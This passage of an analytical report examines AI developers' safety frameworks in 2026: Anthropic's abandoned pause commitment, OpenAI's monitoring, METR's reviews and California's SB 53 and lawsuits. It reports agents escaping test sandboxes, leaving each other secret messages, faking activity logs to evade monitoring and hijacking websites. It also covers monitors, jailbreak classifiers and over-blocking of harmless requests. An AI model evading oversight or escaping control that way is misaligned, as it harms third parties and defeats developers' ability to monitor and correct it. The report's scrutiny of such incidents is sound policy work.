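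OpenAI, Google and xAI gave much the same answer, that the rule was sound but did not cover the model in question. When a company interprets its own framework, giving this answer is even easier than rewriting the framework, because the text can stay as it is. The unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord could take a dispute about its terms to arbitration, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle a dispute about an AI framework before the model ships.

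xAI's case also suggests why a company might prefer vague rules. Its honesty limit was a single number, so anyone could see that the model had failed. Google's rule turned on what counts as a "material" increase, and the argument over it never reached a clear end.

### Evidence that the frameworks affect the work

OpenAI's framework had some effect on what its staff did, even in the disputed release, so it was not purely ceremonial. After GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on three hacking tests, OpenAI activated safeguards against misuse that it had not previously needed for cybersecurity. It monitored conversations, sent some risky requests to a weaker model and required identity checks from customers who often did high-risk work.

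These measures inconvenienced paying customers. On deliberately difficult test prompts, more than 60 percent of the monitor's alarms were false, and OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous requests. A company interested only in appearances would have little reason to make that tradeoff.

OpenAI also published results that made the safeguards look weak, whereas Massey's managers recorded the hazards they knew about in a second set of books. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of OpenAI's system and found six methods that got past it on every sample request. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed such a method in about 10 hours. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that the other layers of protection would suffice. Outsiders could inspect that decision afterwards but had no power to change it.

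The events of summer 2026 are more persuasive because they slowed OpenAI's own research. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. Staff were expected to halt the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

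The Hugging Face attack explains much of this, but for at least one model, a threshold in the framework directly changed what staff had to do. On August 7, OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. Two days later, the company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

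OpenAI might have taken similar steps without a framework, since it had its own good reasons to stop its models from attacking other companies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attributed the chemical industry's better record on accidents to self-interest too, because a safer plant saves its owner money. This incentive is weaker where outsiders would bear most of the harm.

Comparing companies doesn't show whether frameworks or incentives lead to better risk assessment either. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a C+ for assessing risks, while the four companies without a framework all failed. But more careful companies may be more likely both to write a framework and to test their models. xAI had a framework and got a D-, so having one doesn't guarantee a good grade.

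OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute when its outside testing takes place relative to internal use. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Outside testing that late may find a danger to the public in time, but not one that arises while the company's own staff are using the model.

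## What became of AI developers' promises to pause

In a pause commitment, a developer promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. This is the hardest promise in a frontier safety framework to keep, because the developer may have to let competitors pull ahead. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, but still delayed new models in November 2026.

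### The wording in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at level 3 and need much stronger protection against theft and abuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet a level's safeguards in time.

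Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level, so that a model just under the warning line could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of that level. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, staff would pause training and analyse the risk. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

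Anthropic's commitment to pause did not depend on competitors. When the company judged how much danger a model added, it would not count the danger from other companies' models, so a rival's recklessness would not justify continuing. It described one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and said it would then consult governments and make its case in public. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

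### How the wording changed

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic allowed six months between tests and acknowledged that nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Few companies would publicly admit to a three-day delay, and Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, but both brought the policy closer to what its staff were already doing.

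The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a promise to pause training if security fell short, but the company could first try interim measures that its chief executive approved. A footnote reversed the company's position on rivals. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

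The same version narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it put its level 3 safeguards into effect and had to meet the standard.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the general commitment with two narrower ones.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Role of competitors |
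|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever the safeguards for a level are not ready | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | When interim measures fail, or when a new model in training matches one whose security is not ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
| February 2026 | When it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or when every close rival has strong safeguards and it does not | They decide whether Anthropic has to delay |

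Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Neither condition for a delay applies if several developers are close together and one is careless, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A clarification in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is true of any company.

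### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers had already tied their promises to what rivals did. In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, or develop it further if the risk stayed above "high". In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

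Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols. From February 2025 it presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework, published that same month, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a rival had an equally dangerous model, Meta's could fall back below the threshold.

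### The reasons for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. In the four-cost model, this makes c enormous, while changing the policy would mainly expose Anthropic to some criticism.

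He also thought that the promise was distorting how Anthropic judged its own models. Saying that a model had crossed one of these lines could be extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

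Gap's suppliers may have faced a similar temptation once failing an audit carried a penalty. Two possible remedies are to lighten the penalty and to have an outsider decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, as the Accord's engineers decided which factories were unsafe. Anthropic chose the lighter penalty and has only begun to experiment with outsiders.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would have helped, even if Anthropic had kept its word. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that its models are safe or persuade others that they are dangerous, so a pause would look like crying wolf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

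That may be correct, but it was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic chose to make the commitment unilateral. Karnofsky goes further and does not believe such a policy will make any frontier developer unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. He expects a company that made the promise only to look good to abandon it as soon as it would clearly constrain the company. He thinks Anthropic is different because many of its people sincerely want to reduce risk, yet Anthropic gave up its promise before it could constrain the company.

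### Whether it was ever a promise

Critics argued that Anthropic had promised nothing because it was free to amend the policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company. If Anthropic could change the condition at any time, the reader argued, "That's not how commitments work." Another reader wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. A third reader pointed out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to gain financially from the company's success.

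Karnofsky now describes the old pause commitments as "implied" and regrets that the policy gave so strong an impression of them. This understates the 2023 text, which used the words "commit to pause" in bold type. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the early policy as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In Anthropic's favour, the 2023 version described how the board could amend it, and by 2025 Anthropic had warned of this kind of retreat in the footnote on rivals.

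Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its promise, but the policy was not merely ceremonial, and critics go too far if they mean that it had no effect. Karnofsky credits it with much of Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He says researchers prioritized classifiers that detect dangerous requests largely because the policy required them. Many departments then had to fit the classifiers into products and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky is describing his own project, but customers could see the blocked requests for themselves.

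He thinks most of the old policy's effect came from a public goal that staff would be embarrassed to miss, not from the threat of a pause. If so, Anthropic lost little by removing the threat. But employees worked under both at once, so we can't tell from the policy's successes which one mattered.

### Goals, risk reports and reviewers

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will openly grade itself. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. A company can meet goals like these by starting a project or writing a report, neither of which shows that its models are safer. A better goal, which Anthropic could miss even after trying hard, is for its own testers to find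 more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding flaws.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Under version 3.0 of its policy, an outsider has to review the report only if it covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether a model goes ahead. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was the policy's fifth version in less than five months.

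The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered models up to July 15, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in the report, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions and that the company had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour.

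### What METR found

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Its review of the part on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or the training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would conclude.

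The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on November 5 and covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR received the unredacted report and extensive private data. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

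That threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic had told the public that its indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but it concealed how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

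In a broader study released the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race is one of the dangers the policy is meant to reduce, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the most important evidence.

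### The threshold in November

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In the first version of the prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to be candid there that its own policy did not provide.

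A similar finding would have had much heavier consequences under the old policy. As of May 2025, that policy required, at minimum, security against state-level attackers for any model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build this protection in time without something close to a pause. Under the current policy, the company instead carries out its own plans, such as logging all critical development work and testing its models more thoroughly for misalignment.

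Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than nine months before it would probably have had to choose between keeping the promise and openly breaking it. That choice was not certain, because the two thresholds are not identical, the November finding depends on models that don't exist yet, and the 2025 footnote on rivals might have let Anthropic lower its safeguards anyway. The removal fits the view that companies abandon commitments when they become burdensome. Exposure explains little of it, since Anthropic acted before anyone could accuse it of a breach.

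### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's work, similar to an employee's. By the end of November METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture had people inside the company. They are supposed to check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all taken part in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside companies, but that assessment covered a single month.

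In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

The October and November reviews suggest that he judges METR's candour too harshly, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its client's evidence far from adequate. He is right that METR lacks authority. Unlike the Accord's engineers, it can only publish, and Anthropic can redact what it publishes. Embedded evaluators also work with the same people every day, and that familiarity may become a problem, as it seems to have done with factory auditors.

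### The delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. The company gave itself six more weeks, though Amodei said the pause might last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the company will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

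Amodei called these delays costly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced them, he also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because only the company has the launch dates it planned before it found the problem and an estimate of the sales it lost. Its embedded evaluators could at least confirm the dates. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and a six-week delay may have cost it little. The limits on staff probably set the company back more, because it relies on its own models to speed up its research.

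The written policy probably did not require the delay. Version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking, which was a main concern in November, and its specific promises about classifiers are about chemical and biological weapons. The policy may still have contributed indirectly if, as Karnofsky argues, it had given Anthropic the classifiers and a staff used to meeting a standard before release. But Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. Models from several companies, including its own, had escaped their test environments that summer, voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections, and the company was preparing to sell shares.

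OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion. OpenAI still had a framework with conditions for stopping, while Anthropic had dropped most of its own, yet both companies slowed down within months of serious incidents. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a recent scare influences developers more than the wording of a policy. If so, developers may become less careful as the scare fades.

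Amodei still thinks that halting AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". But he favours pausing training when safeguards fall behind, and would like a federal body to have the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Until one does, Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes. If a rival releases a stronger model before January and Anthropic still waits, outsiders will have better evidence that it is willing to accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution.

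## Do laws built on company frameworks strengthen them?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February, Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause, because the law lets a company amend its framework and because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the law.

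### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

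The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

When a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, with the results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A company breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

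Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to notify the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. These reports are confidential too, though the office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

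Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report serious dangers, or breaches of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. The company may not retaliate, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed which employees qualify for protection. An engineer who discovers a danger in someone else's project would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53 itself also doesn't protect an employee who goes public, as Desiree Fixler did about DWS.

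Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties takes in more than $1 million a day.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws enacted in New York and Illinois, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less discretion. Signing is voluntary and signatories still write their own frameworks, but they must assess four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

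| | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can punish, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company, on subjects listed in the law | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not audit | The Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The company, on subjects listed in the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
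| EU code | The company, within a code drafted by independent experts | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026.

### Two predictions

Supporters of these laws expect them to strengthen voluntary promises, since a company that breaks its framework now also breaks the law. In the four-cost model, this raises L, the penalty for getting caught.

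Sceptics expect these laws to weaken company frameworks, because the law holds a company only to what it wrote. A promise to delay a release until an outside laboratory has confirmed the safeguards is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a developer's lawyers will prefer the second wording and advise against any ambitious clause the company might fail to keep. Edelman's work on discrimination law also suggests a risk that judges will come to treat a published framework as proof that the company took care.

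Both predictions depend on the penalty being large enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a framework contains 20 precise promises, that the company has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of them in a year, and that the state catches every breach and imposes the maximum:

expected penalty in a year = 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $1 million

A company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to reorganise its safety work, or to strip its framework of content, just to avoid the fine. Bad publicity and legal fees could easily cost it more than the fine, and would give it some reason to do either.

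### One document for the law and another for the public

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document about what best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". That is a respectable reason to keep a voluntary policy, since a company may be more willing to try a demanding standard if failing to meet it doesn't break the law.

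The compliance framework goes further than the voluntary policy in at least one area. Anthropic says the framework sorts models into tiers and covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, while version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. But the promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic withdrew that promise two months after publishing the compliance framework.

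Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew, though it was referring mainly to transparency practices. Anthropic made its own retreat publicly, with a new policy and a long defence. SB 53 requires little more than that, so even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

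A company may not be able to choose which of its documents the law applies to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy quite well. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents, but apparently nobody has yet asked a court to decide.

OpenAI also has two documents, and the differences between them have already caused a dispute. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to assess each new model for the same four dangers as the EU code and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI published evaluations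 under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, a watchdog, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". But the newer document also says what the company will do, so calling it an explanation is not a good answer. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it never assigned the tiers, and may have broken the duty to publish summaries of its assessments if it assigned them but kept them private.

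SB 53 therefore made this breach easier to allege than the one in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. A duty to publish results raises the chance that a company will be caught, though the penalty is small.

The sceptics' prediction has less support so far. OpenAI wrote a fairly precise document after SB 53 took effect, but the EU code also calls for risk tiers, so that precision is probably due more to European rules than to SB 53. Some frameworks did become vaguer, but xAI removed its numerical limits in August 2025, a month before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The separation of the two documents is more worrying, because a company can win approval with one and be accountable to the state for the other.

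California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The Midas Project's complaints about Astra and, in February, about GPT-5.3-Codex have led to no public action under the law. Until a court interprets it, neither a company nor its critics can know whether courts will accept the company's reading of its own framework.

### The incidents that the law missed

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though it was the kind of event people had in mind when they called for an AI safety law. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

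KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack fell outside the law because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and because it began during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

The first reason is sound, but the second is open to argument. SB 53 excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. But the law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the state could reply that it did not. That reply would probably succeed, because the threshold for a catastrophe is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

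SB 53 did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered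 the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but an auditor with a legal right to investigate could at least have asked the questions OpenAI ruled out.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously lobbied against. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition is narrow and might exclude agents that took over a website without reaching anything confidential.

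The request also matched OpenAI's own practice, since it had extended its monitoring that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the change could hold back smaller competitors that can't afford it. OpenAI itself spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Both motives are plausible, and a rule that makes rivals adopt one company's costly precautions may be worth having even if that company benefits. It would also remove the excuse that a careful developer only loses ground to a careless one.

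### Pressure from outside SB 53

In the most forceful government action of 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. It used export controls, a power that does not depend on company frameworks. The order kept both models off the market for 19 days, until July 1, which no framework had done by then. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, officials can use such a power for reasons that have little to do with safety, and companies can't prepare for an unpublished standard.

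The Federal Trade Commission has mainly demanded information. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could change how it designs its models, but no such change is public yet.

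State attorneys general first acted in response to the Hugging Face attack, when a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that their letter also told the company to stop the testing that had led to the attack. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and tightened its monitoring that month. The letter may have added little, because OpenAI had promised the report before the states wrote and the attack itself was reason enough to improve the monitoring.

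California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If so, the investigation has already produced more information about such incidents than SB 53's reporting rules, which probably did not cover most of them.

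The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. California would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. But the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order it to change its practices, and SB 53 doesn't provide for either remedy.

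The deception and nuisance claims could have different effects. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. That claim resembles the greenwashing cases, and a company can answer it by promising less. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public regardless of what OpenAI said about that danger, so a judge who accepted the claim could order the company to change how it tests its models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The case is too new to have changed anything by itself.

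Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, especially children, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Those cases concern the safety of a consumer product and don't test the frontier frameworks.

Liability to investors probably led Anthropic to disclose in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although its maximum penalty is $1 million, and investors' losses from a misleading prospectus could be far larger. But liability to investors gives a company little reason to reduce its risks as long as it describes them accurately.

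### California's proposals of November 2026

Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released recommendations for changing the framework. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline rules. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

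The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Part of the system is already set out in law, since Newsom recently signed one bill on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

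The best argument against detailed state rules is that they would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they should design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, and SB 53 can produce the evidence for better ones. The American Enterprise Institute's report also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly. Wijen made a similar argument about uniform standards for timber and fish.

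Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has since joined OpenAI. One of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. All three worked on the report before changing jobs, and its argument deserves an answer regardless of who employs them now. The report also accepts that SB 53 should not be the final policy and that the government needs more information about serious incidents.

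SB 53, however, is flexible mainly for the companies. They can rewrite their frameworks in 30 days, but the state can't easily change the law's definitions. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update some of them, such as which developers the law covers. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that in the final version, a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed the bill, wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules. A regulator able to update the reporting rules could have added test escapes to the list of incidents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

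The state could set a few minimum requirements, such as continuous monitoring of agents and prompt reports of any escape, and leave the methods to the companies. How well this works would depend largely on what the independent testers examine. An AI auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own framework might achieve as little as the auditors of Responsible Care, who checked procedures rather than emissions.

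A shutdown power would also need an official willing to use it against a large employer. Federal inspectors had a similar power at the Upper Big Branch mine, where they could declare a pattern of violations, but they had not used it when the mine exploded.

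## How long do commitments survive exposure?

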